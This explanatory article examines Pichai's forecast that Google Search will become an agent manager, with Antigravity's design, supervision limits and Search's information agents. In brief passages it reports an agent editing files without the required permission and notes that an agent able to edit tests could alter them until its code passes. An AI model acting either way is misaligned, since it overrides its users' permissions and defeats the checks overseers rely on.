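# Sundar Pichai's forecast that Google Search will become an AI agent manager

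## What Pichai said in April 2026 and what he meant by it

For most of its history, Google Search has responded to a few typed words with a ranked list of web pages. On 7 April 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, forecast that Search would become an "agent manager", in which people complete tasks and have "many threads running". He was speaking on Cheeky Pint, a podcast where John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviews founders and executives. The investor Elad Gil joined Collison and asked most of the questions about Search, which took up about four minutes of the 72-minute conversation.

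An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and tools such as a web browser to take several steps towards a goal without anyone specifying each step. If a traveller asks about trains to Edinburgh on Friday, a simple chatbot writes an answer, while an agent could compare fares, check the traveller's calendar and fill in the booking form. An agent manager is an interface from which one person starts several agents, follows their work, corrects them and stops them. Pichai did not define "thread", but he most likely meant one continuing task with its own instructions, history and results, kept separate from other tasks like a conversation in an email thread. A person with many threads running might have one agent looking for a flat while another compares insurance.

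Google had already moved Search some way from the list of links. In May 2024, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search latency and Google's $180bn bet*, it launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on the ordinary results page. In March 2025 it began testing AI Mode, a conversational version of Search in which users ask full-sentence questions and then follow up. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives Google's own figures of more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than a billion for AI Mode, about a year after its launch.

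Since July 2025 AI Mode has also had a feature called Deep Search, which handles what Pichai calls "deep research" queries. It runs many searches on one subject, reads the results and writes a report. This takes minutes, while an ordinary search takes a fraction of a second. The task is asynchronous, meaning the user can do something else while it runs. Pichai based his case for the agent manager partly on this feature.

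### The exchange about Search

Just before the subject came up, Pichai explained that teams working on Search have "latency budgets". A team that makes Search three milliseconds faster may use half of the saving for new features, and the user gets the other half. He put the total improvement at 30% over five years.

Gil then asked about personal agents, for which milliseconds would hardly matter. He said people were talking about chat as the new interface, and about agents that would act for their owner instead of waiting for a typed query. Such an agent would plan a trip, whereas today's user asks questions about trips. Gil asked whether Search was a way of distributing other things, a product with a future of its own, or one of many ways for people to deal with the world.

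Pichai chose none of the three options. He said that each change in technology lets people do more with Search, and that Google has to incorporate the new abilities. With smartphones, for example, Search had to adapt to someone coming out of a New York subway station and wanting to get somewhere. He predicted that "a lot of what are just information-seeking queries will be agentic in Search," and that people would be completing tasks, with many threads running.

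Transcripts of the subway example disagree about whether the person leaving the station is looking for web pages. The person is not looking for them in the Cheeky Pint podcast's transcript, but is in the transcription printed in Search Engine Journal's *Google's CEO Predicts Search Will Become An AI Agent Manager*, which then asks whether Google would show that person a page or merely summarize it. The podcast's version makes better sense because Pichai was explaining how phones changed what people wanted from Search, and a traveller who still wanted a list of pages would not illustrate that change.

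Gil then asked, "Will Search exist in 10 years?" As Pichai began to reply, Gil asked whether it would just evolve into something. "It keeps evolving," Pichai said. "Search would be an agent manager in which you're doing a lot of things." He compared this with Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with several agents, which he uses himself. In Antigravity, he said, "you have a bunch of agents doing stuff", and he could see Search doing "versions of those things".

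Many readers saw a firmer version of that sentence. Haynes's *What I learned about the future of search and AI* quotes Pichai as saying that Search "will be" an agent manager, and Search Engine Journal put "will" in its headline. But the quotation in Search Engine Journal's article has "would be", followed by a spoken "right" that the podcast's tidier transcript omits. Search Engine Roundtable's *Jarvis Approaching* (2026), which links to the clip, and Goodwin's *Sundar Pichai sees Google Search evolving into an 'agent manager'* also have "would be". That wording fits the context, since Gil had just asked Pichai to imagine the world in a decade.

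The difference is small. Less than a minute earlier, Pichai had said, with no conditional, that many queries "will be agentic". So he was more definite about what people would do in Search than about what Search would then be, and he gave no date for either.

Pichai used the phrase "agent manager", which came from software, three times in the interview, once about Search and twice about programming. When Collison asked what had most made him feel the arrival of very powerful AI, Pichai described giving a complex coding task to a system and watching it work "in some agent manager world", without ever opening the program engineers normally use to write code. Later he used almost the same words about teams inside Google that had changed how they work. He was predicting that a way of working he already knew from engineering would reach people who use Search.

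Collison asked whether search would survive as a product if it meant a prompt of at most one line that returns ranked results rather than simply the right answer. Pichai replied that deep research queries in AI Mode already fall outside that definition, and that people had adapted to them. "I think people will do long-running tasks," he said, adding that these could be asynchronous.

This is the closest he came to arguing that people will hand over longer jobs, since some who used to expect an immediate answer now wait several minutes for a better one. That is reasonable evidence of patience, but a deep research query only produces text to read, while booking the trip in Gil's example would spend money and commit the traveller to dates. Pichai's phrases, "completing tasks" and "getting a bunch of stuff done", cover research, monitoring and purchases, and he did not say which Search would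 take on first or how much an agent might do without asking.

Gil tried once more, comparing search to life, which began as single cells and now includes complex organisms. He asked whether the old form of search would go away, leaving an agent as the interface and no search box. Pichai answered that devices would change and that input and output would "radically change", but he did not say whether the search box would disappear. He said people can "paralyze" themselves by thinking ten years ahead. The models would be dramatically different in a year, he said, and it was exciting to plan one year ahead.

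Gil suggested that the search box may not survive as the main interface in ten years, and PPC Land summarized this part of the discussion that way. Pichai neither accepted nor rejected the suggestion. He said Google would keep working on both Search and Gemini, its AI assistant, and that the two would overlap in some ways and "profoundly diverge" in others.

### The 2027 date and the Antigravity example

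Coverage of the interview linked the forecast to two things from other parts of the conversation. Search Engine Journal's *What Pichai's Interview Reveals About Google's Search Direction* (2026) makes both links. It also wrongly names Patrick Collison, Stripe's chief executive, as the interviewer, when the interviewers were his brother John and Gil.

One is the year 2027. Almost an hour after the exchange about Search, Collison described how Stripe sets a budget for the year and then revises its forecast three times. Each revision is based on what people know about the state of the business, some of it in documents and some in their heads. He asked whether an AI could do this with no human involved, and in which quarter Google would produce its first forecast that way.

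Pichai did not name a quarter, but he expected 2027 to be "an important inflection point for certain things" in "some of these areas". He expected the staff who make the forecasts to start producing them through agents, check the results in the conventional way for a while, and eventually switch over. Collison took him to mean office work outside engineering, and no one mentioned Search in the exchange. Pichai added that startups have an advantage here because Google must retrain its existing employees.

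Search Engine Journal reports Collison's question correctly, but then presents 2027 as part of a timeline for the whole vision and advises businesses that depend on Search to prepare for it. Haynes departs further from the original, writing in a heading that AI agents will improve dramatically in 2027. PPC Land stays closer to what Pichai said. It gives 2027 as the year for work outside engineering, with financial forecasting as its example, then extends the idea to the planning, reporting and budgeting of marketing teams. Pichai did not offer 2027 as a launch date. In the exchange about Search, he had mentioned planning one year ahead, without saying what Google would have ready by then. Google may well build agents for the public sooner if its own staff work through agents, but that is a guess about its pace.

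The other misplaced item is an anecdote about how Pichai stays in touch with the experience of ordinary users. Collison had asked him about this, mentioning that the head of the delivery company DoorDash still makes deliveries himself. Pichai said that he sets aside time to use unreleased versions of Google's products. He had recently talked to Gemini Live, Gemini's voice mode, for half an hour on a single topic while stretching in the gym. He also reads complaints on X. After Google launches a product, he asks an internal version of Antigravity what people thought of it and what the five worst and five best things they are saying are. The agent summarizes the reactions, which used to take him far more time.

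Pichai was using an internal tool for employees, though Search Engine Journal described him as "using search as a task-completion tool". He asked a question about public opinion and got an answer, as he would with a search, which may be why he sees the step from Antigravity to Search as a short one. As he told it, the story involves one request and one agent, so it illustrates delegation better than the management of many threads.

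Near the end of the interview, Pichai said that Google had "just last week" rolled out Antigravity, which is called Jet Ski inside the company, to the Search team. He meant that the employees who build Search had received a new tool for their own work, though this remark could also be misread as announcing a release to people who use Search.

### Tasks that keep running

Pichai said more about consumers when Collison turned to product requests. Collison had noticed the popularity of OpenClaw, an agent that people install and run themselves and that keeps working between conversations. He wanted something as simple as a round-up each morning of the news that interests him. That requires persistence, meaning the system has to remember the instruction and act on it each day without a new prompt. Collison said none of the mainstream AI apps allowed this and asked whether it was coming.

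Pichai said he thought the answer was yes, "directionally". He said users should be able to have "persistent long-running tasks in a reliable, secure way", and Google would have to think through "identity, access, et cetera". He called this "the agentic future" and described bringing it to consumers as a frontier Google was looking at. He announced no product and again gave no date.

Those conditions are most of the difficulty. A user can repeat a search that goes wrong, but a task that runs every morning can go wrong every morning, so it has to be more reliable than a single answer. Identity concerns how a website or another program can tell whom an agent is acting for. Access concerns which accounts and files the agent may open, and what it may do there. Haynes, who is enthusiastic about Antigravity and has built many things with it, wrote that she had not yet set up OpenClaw because she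 did not know enough about security to make it safe. If someone with her experience hesitates, a product for everyone who uses Google has to be safe without relying on its users to secure it.

Google had not solved the problem for its own staff either. Collison described an "intelligence overhang", the gap between what AI models can do and what companies get out of them, and blamed it partly on data that agents are not allowed to access. Pichai agreed, saying that identity and access controls were "real hard problems" and among the main things slowing the spread of agents within Google. He also cited the consequences of mistakes in services as large as Google's.

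He also sketched how the consumer version might work. A full coding model would sit beneath the interface, so the system could write and run small programs to complete a task. It would need the right "harness" (the software that connects a model to its tools) and the right "skills" (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work). It would also have to run somewhere secure, both on the user's device and in Google's data centres, so that the task continues after the user puts the phone away.

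Pichai first said that 1% of the world already lives like this, then corrected himself to 0.1%, or roughly eight million people. He was plainly estimating on the spot and cited no data. He had in mind people who build such tools for themselves. By his own estimate, then, the forecast about Search generalizes from the habits of a small group, most of them presumably technical, to a product that billions use. The habits of people who enjoy directing several agents at work may not predict what others want when they search for something simple, such as a plumber's phone number.

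Collison had asked about AI apps in general, and Pichai answered about "consumer interfaces", without saying that these persistent tasks would be part of Search. The two parts of the interview fit together well enough, since "many threads running" is hard to imagine without persistence, but the reader has to infer the connection.

### What he had said before

Pichai had been promising large changes to Search for some time. In December 2024 he told Andrew Ross Sorkin of the *New York Times* that Search would "continue to change profoundly" in 2025 and would tackle more complex questions than ever before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Watch Google CEO Sundar Pichai Interview Say Search To Profoundly Change* (2024). He said people would be surprised by what it could do even early in the year. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO* quotes him at greater length and shows that he expected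 slower progress behind the scenes. He said "the low hanging fruit is gone" and that the next breakthroughs would have to come in planning and reasoning. Agents depend on both, but he did not mention agents in those passages. He still described users as asking questions, though harder ones.

In October 2025, Pichai told investors that AI was driving an "expansionary moment for Search", a phrase he would use again on the podcast (*Alphabet earnings Q3 2025*, 2025). He reported that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users and that its US queries had doubled over the quarter. An analyst then asked whether AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search would still exist side by side in one or two years. Pichai replied that Google once had separate searches for text, images and video and later merged them into "universal search", and that users could expect similar simplification (Alphabet,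 *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). Most of the discussion of agents on the call came from Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, who talked about shopping and travel and described agentic features as an addition to the way people look for information.

Pichai had previously talked about better answers to longer questions. In April 2026, he talked about tasks, several of which could run at once while the user is elsewhere. Search Engine Journal describes a steady movement from the abstract to the concrete in these statements. They did become more concrete about what Search would do, but not about when. In December 2024, Pichai was vague about what would change but named a year, so anyone could check his promise, and Google released AI Mode and Deep Search within the year he named. The agent manager is much easier to picture, but he gave no deadline for it.

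Pichai kept returning to the idea over the following months. When Nilay Patel of The Verge asked him whether Google's AI search box, app-building tools and agents should become one product, he answered "It will", according to Search Engine Land's *Sundar Pichai*. By October, he was describing the future of Search as an "agentic layer", as Montti (2026) reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Views Search Absorbed Into Agentic Layer*.

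## How one person manages many agents at once

Antigravity, Pichai's model for the future of Search, is a tool for programmers. Google launched it in November 2025 as a code editor with a second window, the Agent Manager, for people who would rather direct agents than write code themselves. Google tells users in the window's documentation, *Agent Manager*, that they can "oversee dozens of agents simultaneously". Search has mostly handled one request at a time, and its engineers work to shorten the wait for each reply.

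### The millisecond budgets of Search

In an ordinary search, a person types a query, waits for the results and decides what to do next. The person does nothing else while waiting, so the wait should be too short to notice. Google used to print the time each search took beside the results, which Collison described on Cheeky Pint as "sort of showing off".

Google still limits how much latency, the delay between a request and the reply, its Search teams can add. Pichai said that a team might have a budget of 10 or 30 milliseconds, depending on what it is working on, and that Google rigorously reviews latency against those budgets. A team keeps only half of the time it saves, so one that has used up its budget would have to save 12 milliseconds before it could launch a feature that adds 6.

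Many teams contribute to the same results page, and their small delays can add up to one that people notice. A 6-millisecond delay is too short to notice on its own. Gil put the threshold of human perception in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and Pichai agreed.

Shaving a few milliseconds off an agent's work is pointless when the agent runs for 20 minutes. Few users will watch for that long. They will do something else and come back, so designers have to reduce the time users spend on each agent when they return.

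### A task in Antigravity, step by step

In *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*, Copes (2026) has an agent build a calculator for runners, starting from an empty folder. The runner enters a distance and a finish time, and the calculator shows the pace and predicts times for other races. A programmer could write it by hand in an afternoon, but with Antigravity the programmer describes it and then mostly reads what the agent produces.

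Google's beginner's guide starts with a project, which is one or more folders on the user's computer and a set of permissions for the agents that work there. Inside the project, the user opens what Google calls a "conversation thread" and types the task. This is the closest thing in Antigravity to the threads in Pichai's forecast. The guide's first threads are for non-coding tasks: the user asks for the news in one and sports news in another, and both stay in the sidebar under the same project.

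If the user types /plan before a request, the agent writes an implementation plan before it starts work. The user can then comment on the plan or click "Proceed". Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage because no code depends on the plan yet. Another command, /grill-me, makes the agent question the user about the details before it begins, which should help people who have only partly decided what they want.

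The agent then writes the code, runs it, and fixes whatever fails. Copes says "you mostly don't watch it type". Meanwhile, the user can open other conversations and set other agents to work. An agent can also split its task among subagents that it creates and instructs, so one conversation in the sidebar may involve several agents.

A user who has been away needs some way to find out what happened. The agent in Google's Antigravity produces what the company calls artifacts, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. The user can check these instead of scrolling through a log of every command the agent ran, which Google called "tedious" when it launched Antigravity. In one exercise in *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, Google's guide to the code editor, the agent writes a to-do list application. It may then open the application in a browser, add and change a few tasks,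 and write a "walkthrough" that summarizes the test, sometimes with a recording.

Google's beginner's guide presents artifacts as the solution to a "trust gap", because the agent produces something to prove it fixed a bug instead of just claiming it did. Some artifacts are stronger proof than others. A code diff lists exactly which lines changed, while a screenshot shows only that a page looked right at one moment. A walkthrough is the agent's own account of its work, so a user who relies on it is still taking the agent's word. All of them are quicker to check than a log, and the time a check takes largely determines how many agents one person can manage.

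Agents need the user's permission for some steps, such as opening a browser. The Agent Manager collects these requests in an inbox, which also shows when a plan is ready to review and when a task is complete, according to Future Fiction Academy's *Using the Agent Manager*. Sugue (2026) reports in *Google launches cloud developer plugin for Antigravity* that an add-on for Google's cloud services blocks any change that would cost money until the user approves it.

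Users can also remove most of these interruptions. They can set the agent to carry out its plans without review, and use the /goal command to tell it to work without asking for input until the task is finished. Each project has its own settings, so a user can set stricter rules for a company's payment system than for a calculator for runners.

The user corrects an agent by commenting on its work, much as people do in Google Docs. In the to-do list exercise, the user comments on the screenshot to ask for an orange theme instead of the blue one. The agent makes the change, checks the result and updates the walkthrough.

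At the end, the user can review the changes line by line, or accept or reject them all without looking at the details. If the result is still wrong, an undo command returns the project to an earlier point in the conversation. The user may also have to finish the job. According to AI Engineer's coverage of a 2025 talk, an Antigravity engineer named Hou described the code editor as the place where developers take a task from 80% to 100%. He used the figures to describe the handover and had not measured how much of a task agents complete.

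### What changed in Antigravity during 2026

When Pichai made his comparison in April, the Agent Manager was still part of a code editor. In May, at its annual developer conference, Google released Antigravity 2.0, a separate desktop application without an editor. Google's *Building the agentic future* (2026) lists among the application's features parallel agents, subagents and scheduled tasks, which let an agent start work at a set time without a new request.

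Google DeepMind explained the split in *Introducing Google Antigravity 2.0*. It had always expected agents to spread from coding to other office work, and it thought that combining an editor and a manager in one application would confuse people who do not write code. The developers were pleased that many users had already adopted the Agent Manager for other tasks, but admitted it was "not particularly intuitive" for them. So a month after Pichai pointed to Antigravity as an example of what Search would become, its developers thought the version he had been describing was a poor fit for the general public.

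Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, called the release of the new version "rushed, sloppy, and poorly thought out". An update replaced his editor with a second copy of the manager. He also reported complaints that the Gemini model behind the new version edited files without asking, and that a day's allowance on the $100-a-month plan could run out in minutes. The complaint about editing matters most for supervision, because a permission step is of little use if the agent skips it.

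In November, version 2.29 of Google Antigravity introduced remote agents, which run on Google's computers and keep working while the user's own machine is asleep, according to HelenTech's *Google Antigravity 2.29 が公開*. They require a paid Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription. Pichai had said in April that a consumer version would need to run in Google's data centres as well as on the device, and remote agents give programmers something close to that.

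On 9 November, Google introduced a layout called Knowledge Work for people who use agents for research, documents and presentations. It said tens of thousands of its employees outside software engineering, in departments such as sales, finance and law, were using Antigravity every week. That is the best evidence so far that managing agents can appeal to people who do not program. But they work for the company that makes the tool and use it for their jobs, and Google gave no figures on how many agents each of them runs or how good the results are.

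The same week, Google introduced /swarm, a command that assigns a team of agents to one large programming task. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that divide the work, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their output. Users launched tens of thousands of swarms within a couple of days, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*, although many of those launches may have come from people trying out a new feature.

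In the same post, Google warned against using parallel agents for everything. Running several agents on a powerful model at every step of a routine task slows the work down and uses up the user's allowance. For everyday jobs, Google offered Orchestrator, an option that switches a single task between a stronger model and a more economical one as the difficulty changes.

With subagents, swarms and verifiers, software takes over part of the supervision. The person might give one instruction and check one result, however many agents worked on it. If Search adopts the same approach, its users may have far fewer threads to manage than there are agents running, which would suit most of them better.

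### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers met this problem long before there were coding agents. In the early 2000s Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University helped develop a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep busy. It depends on how long a robot can work unattended and how much attention it needs each time:

number of agents = time an agent works unattended ÷ attention it needs each time + 1

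Suppose each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, in which the user reads its report and gives it the next instruction. While one agent works, the user can attend to five others, so one person can manage six agents without keeping any of them waiting. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, the user has time for only two others, and the total falls to three.

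Managing Google's "dozens" of agents looks demanding by this measure. If 24 agents each worked alone for 20 minutes at a time, a user could spend no more than 52 seconds on each while keeping them all busy, and would probably accept most of the results unread. If the user spent 4 minutes on each, the agents would have to work unattended for 92 minutes at a time, which some coding agents can do.

Longer tasks let the user run more agents only if the time each agent works alone grows faster than the attention it needs. If an agent works alone for 40 minutes instead of 20 and still needs only 4 minutes of attention, the user can manage eleven agents instead of six. But longer work usually leaves more to check, and if the attention needed also doubles, to 8 minutes, the user can still manage only six.

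Programmers have run into this. Boonstra, an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, works in a team of people and agents, and after days of work on a large feature she had an enormous set of changes for review (Boonstra, 2026). She concluded that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it and fitting it into the rest of the software. This is one team's experience, but the formula predicts the same result when agents produce more and people read no faster.

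The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that every task takes the same time, that two agents never need attention at once, and that the user does nothing else all day. In practice, three agents may finish together, leaving two idle while the user deals with the third.

It also leaves out the time a person needs to switch between tasks. Hou said that Antigravity moves between its editor and its manager in under 100 milliseconds, but the user takes longer, because someone returning to a task has to remember what they asked for, what they had already ruled out, and why. If that takes 2 minutes each time, the 4 minutes of attention become 6 and the number of agents drops from six to four. In the case with 10 minutes of attention, it drops from three to two.

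Experiments with drones suggest that the loss can be larger. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to the formula and tested it on simulated aircraft under one operator. The predicted number of aircraft that one operator could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and did not realize that an aircraft needed them. Even with a highly automated system, in which the operator steps in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

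The percentages do not transfer directly to coding agents, because a drone that waits too long may fail its mission, while a coding agent can usually wait longer. The cause may well transfer, though. An inbox shows the user when an agent has stopped to ask a question, but not when an agent is doing the wrong thing without asking.

### When there is no test to run

Programmers have an advantage because a computer can do much of their checking. The formula includes this advantage in its figure for attention but doesn't show it separately. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the software and check that it does what it should. If an agent changes a calculator program and all 200 tests still pass, the programmer can look at the result for four minutes and move on.

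One of the newest features of Google's Antigravity is the /teamwork command, introduced on 13 November, which sets several agents to try different solutions at once. Automatic checkers then test which solutions work. Google calls these checkers "falsifiers", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*. A falsifier can be a test suite, a simulator, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, or a hardware counter that measures speed. When agents rewrite a large program, the new version has to pass the original tests, unaltered, because an agent that can edit the tests could change them until its code passes.

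A person looking for a flat has a few tests of this kind. Software can check that the flat costs less than £1,500 in rent, has two bedrooms and is less than 40 minutes from work. For a trip to a wedding, it can check that the flight lands before the wedding starts and that the hotel has a room that night. An agent could run all these checks before it reports back, and a good agent manager should require it to.

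The rest is harder to hand over to an agent. No test can tell whether a flat feels gloomy, or whether a garden is worth an extra ten minutes on the train. People often discover what they want by looking, and after three viewings someone who asked for a modern kitchen may care more about road noise. An agent working from the original request would keep finding flats that meet every condition but that the person does not want.

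Checking then takes longer than the work did. Suppose an agent spends 20 minutes compiling a shortlist of ten flats, and the user spends 30 minutes opening the listings, studying the photographs and looking up the streets. The formula gives 1.7, so the user can keep only one agent busy, though that agent may still have saved hours of searching.

The Knowledge Work layout has the same difficulty. It hides the terminal and the code diffs, as Copes notes, which makes sense for people who would not understand them. But diffs are among the most exact evidence that Antigravity produces, and someone who asked for a report or a presentation has to read it to know whether it is good. Actions outside software, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, are also harder to undo than changes to code, which a programmer can reverse by restoring an earlier version of the project.

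Search users would also have less practice than programmers, who supervise agents all day, in projects they know, and have a professional reason to learn the commands. Most people look for a flat once every few years. They will not write rules for their agent or adjust its permissions, so Search would have to choose sensible settings for them and ask only a few questions, at the right moments.

Some everyday tasks are much better suited than programming to running many agents at once. An agent that watches for new flats in one neighbourhood can run for a day and then require five minutes of the user's attention, or none if nothing has appeared. Someone with half an hour each evening could run six such agents, for flats, concert tickets or a second-hand bicycle, without switching between them during the day.

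## Agents that watch the web and report changes

Six weeks after Pichai's interview, Google announced information agents for Search, which monitor a subject in the background and notify the user when something relevant changes. Elizabeth Reid, vice president of Search, wrote in Google's *A new era for AI Search* on 19 May 2026 that people would be able to "create, customize and manage multiple AI agents" in Search, starting with information agents. This is the agent manager Pichai described, though Google did not call it that, and this time the company gave a date, the summer of 2026.

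Information agents are probably the easiest part of the forecast to release, because they only read and report. Wasting a minute on a wrong alert is less serious for the user than losing money on a wrong booking.

Google already had a simpler product for the same purpose. Since 2003, Google Alerts has emailed people when a new web page matches their search terms. The Next Web's *Google wants Search to work while you sleep* (2026) presents the new agents as Google's successor to Alerts.

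### From the request to the alert

A user starts an information agent by describing in AI Mode what to look for. If the request includes a phrase such as "keep me updated on" or "alert me when", Search keeps looking after it has replied, according to Li (2026) in *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents*. Google's main example is a flat hunter who lists every requirement at once. They might ask for an alert when a two-bedroom flat with a balcony comes up in Leith for less than £1,500 a month and within 40 minutes of the office.

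In Google Alerts, the same person would have to reduce this to a few words, such as "two-bedroom flat Leith balcony". Because the alert matches words, it could include a listing that says "no balcony" and miss one with a roof terrace. It also can't calculate the journey time to the office.

Next, the agent plans its work. It splits the question into parts and chooses the tools it needs and the conditions that will count as a change, according to a Google post on X summarized by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). For the flat, one part might cover new listings and another the journey times. AI Mode already does something similar with ordinary questions. It divides a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out" on its help page.

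The agent can search blogs, news sites and social posts, as well as Google's live data on subjects such as finance, shopping and sport. PPC Land (2026) pointed out that Google has not explained how it chooses among these sources or how it weights them. Housing is not among Google's examples of live data, so a flat-hunting agent probably depends on what property sites publish on the open web. If so, it would miss any flat that a letting agency first offers privately to its own clients.

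The new agents differ most from Google Alerts in how they decide when to send an alert. A rent limit is easy to apply, but the agent has to interpret a request for somewhere quiet, or for news that "matters" to a small investor. Google Alerts' keyword matching is crude, but people can see why they received each email and change a word if it was irrelevant. When an information agent sends nothing for a week, it is harder to tell whether no flat met the conditions or the agent misunderstood one of them.

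When the agent finds something, the Google app sends a notification to the user's phone with a written update and links. The update can combine several sources. For example, an agent following a company's shares could report a sharp fall in the price and summarize the earnings report that caused it, whereas Google Alerts would send links to the news for the user to read. The summary is less useful to someone looking for a flat, because the photographs and floor plan are on the listing itself.

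Active topics stay in the user's AI Mode history, where the user can open one to refine it or turn it off, according to Westfield's *How to use Google's new AI agents* (2026). Each agent therefore has its own conversation containing its instructions, which is very close to what Pichai seems to have meant by a thread. People who switch off their history can't return to earlier searches in AI Mode, so they may also find it harder to manage an agent.

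Search now lets a person start, follow, correct and stop several agents, at least of this kind. The controls are basic compared with Antigravity's inbox, because active agents appear in the same list as the user's past conversations.

### How quickly the agent notices

Google describes the checking as continuous but has not published how often an agent visits a given page. The interval matters to someone looking for a flat, because a good one may be gone by the evening.

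Two other Google products run on a schedule. Scheduled actions in the Gemini app run at most once a day, while Gemini Spark, a personal agent for errands, can run every 15 minutes. If new flats appear at random times, an agent that checks every 15 minutes finds them seven and a half minutes late on average, compared with 12 hours for one that checks daily. Li thought speed would be the main advantage of information agents over both products.

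Checking more often takes more work, most of which is wasted. An agent that checks every 15 minutes runs 96 checks a day, even if nothing has changed, and someone has to pay for the computing power each check uses.

*SentinelBench* (2026) compares two ways for an agent to wait for a change. The benchmark has 100 monitoring tasks on ten simulated websites and services, including email, calendars and finance. In one version, the agent sleeps for a fixed time and then looks again. In the other, it sets a condition and a time limit, and can then stay idle while a tool watches the page for changes that might meet the condition. The benchmark measures how soon the agent finishes after the condition becomes true and how much text the model processes along the way.

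The websites are simulated so that events can follow a script, and the researchers therefore know exactly when each condition becomes true. Anyone testing Google's agents on the live web lacks that information. A reviewer can easily count wrong alerts, but to count missed flats, they would have to check every new listing by hand. This may be why coverage of information agents has been mostly announcements and instructions. No reviewer seems to have published figures on how many alerts are right or how many changes the agents miss.

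### From a $99.99 subscription to a free feature

In May, Google promised that subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, its two most expensive AI plans, would get information agents that summer. The Next Web reported that subscribers in the United States would get them first. Google instead released them on 12 June to Ultra subscribers everywhere AI Mode was available, which PPC Land put at more than 200 countries and territories. Ultra cost $99.99 or $199.99 a month, depending on the usage limit.

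Pro subscribers, who paid $19.99, had to wait. Robby Stein, the vice president in charge of Search products, said only that more people would get access over the summer. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents* noted that he gave no date for Pro and did not say whether free users would ever get the agents.

They did so 15 weeks later, on 28 September, when Stein announced that Google was releasing the feature to everyone worldwide (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All*). He mentioned that Pro subscribers had already been using it, so they must have received it between June and then. The release was gradual, and the alerts arrive through the Google app. By December 2026 monitoring was a free part of Search, which is more than Google had promised in May.

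In the announcement, Stein wrote of "info monitoring capabilities" and no longer used the word "agents". He suggested modest uses: tracking new restaurants nearby, holiday activities for children, and products that are back in stock or have dropped in price. He also said the system checks forums and Google's Shopping Graph, a database of more than 60 billion products. A month earlier, AI Mode had gained a tracker just for flight prices, Holt (2026) reported in *Google brings trip-planning features to Search's AI Mode*.

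Google's announcement in May gave no limit on how many agents one person could run. It is also unclear how many of AI Mode's users have started one. The Next Web was cautious about demand, noting that Google Alerts never became a mainstream product and that most people still search only when they need something.

### False alerts and the flat hunter

Even an accurate agent can send mostly wrong alerts when what it is looking for is rare. In a made-up example, property sites publish 200 new listings for flats in a city each day, and 2 of them suit the user. The agent catches 95% of the suitable flats and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore sends about six alerts a day on average, and about four of them are wrong.

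right alerts = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 a day

wrong alerts = 198 × 0.02 = about 4 a day

The user receives about six alerts a day, and only about two are right, because the 2% error rate applies to 198 flats, while the 95% applies to just two.

A better catch rate would barely help, because even if the agent found every suitable flat, the user would still get four wrong alerts for every two right ones. Reducing the share of unsuitable flats it flags from 2% to 0.5% would help much more, leaving about one wrong alert a day. For nine alerts in ten to be right, the agent could flag only about one unsuitable flat in 940.

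The problem gets worse as the user becomes more selective. If only one flat a week is suitable, the original agent sends about 29 alerts a week and 28 of them are wrong. Yet people with unusual requirements have the most to gain from an agent, because they would otherwise search the longest.

Suppose the user has ten such agents, each watching 200 new items a day for a different purpose. Together they send about 59 alerts a day, of which 19 are right. Over 16 waking hours, that is one alert about every 16 minutes. If each alert takes a minute to check, the user spends about an hour a day checking them, including 40 minutes on alerts that are wrong.

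The agents have still reduced 2,000 listings a day, more than anyone could read, to 59. But an hour is a lot to spend on something that was supposed to run in the background, and the user may start to ignore the notifications, including the correct ones. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally* (Southern, 2026) also reported that Search now suggests monitoring tasks while people are looking for something else, so they may collect agents without planning to.

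Splitting the work between an ordinary program and the AI model can remove many of the errors without a better model. Suppose 180 of the 198 unsuitable flats cost too much or have too few bedrooms. An ordinary program can compare those numbers exactly and reject all 180, so the AI model judges only the other 18. At the same 2% error rate, it wrongly flags about one flat every three days. The user then gets roughly two alerts a day, and five out of six are right. Ten agents built this way would send about 23 alerts a day instead of 59. Google has not said whether its agents split the work like this.

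The agent should also remember which flats it has already rejected. If it judged every listing afresh ten times, with a 2% chance of a mistake each time, it would wrongly flag 18% of the unsuitable flats at least once, or 36 false alerts from a single day's listings. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, a model that misreads a listing once will often misread it again, but repeated checks would probably still add some false alerts.

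Missed flats are harder to notice than false alerts. The agent in the example misses one suitable flat every ten days, and the user never hears about it. Making the agent stricter would reduce the false alerts but increase the misses. In a city with few flats to rent, most people would accept some extra notifications to avoid missing a suitable one. Someone waiting for a new restaurant to open would probably prefer fewer notifications. A good agent would ask which kind of mistake matters more to the user, or at least let the user specify it in the request.

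Six alerts that take a minute each are easy to deal with in one sitting after dinner, but more disruptive when they arrive one at a time during a working day. A daily summary would be enough for most subjects, with immediate notifications kept for things that sell out.

### Dashboards and mini apps

People working on a long task need somewhere to keep their decisions, as well as alerts about changes. At the same conference in May, Google promised that Search would build dashboards, trackers and what it calls "mini apps" for tasks that people return to over weeks or months, such as planning a wedding or moving house.

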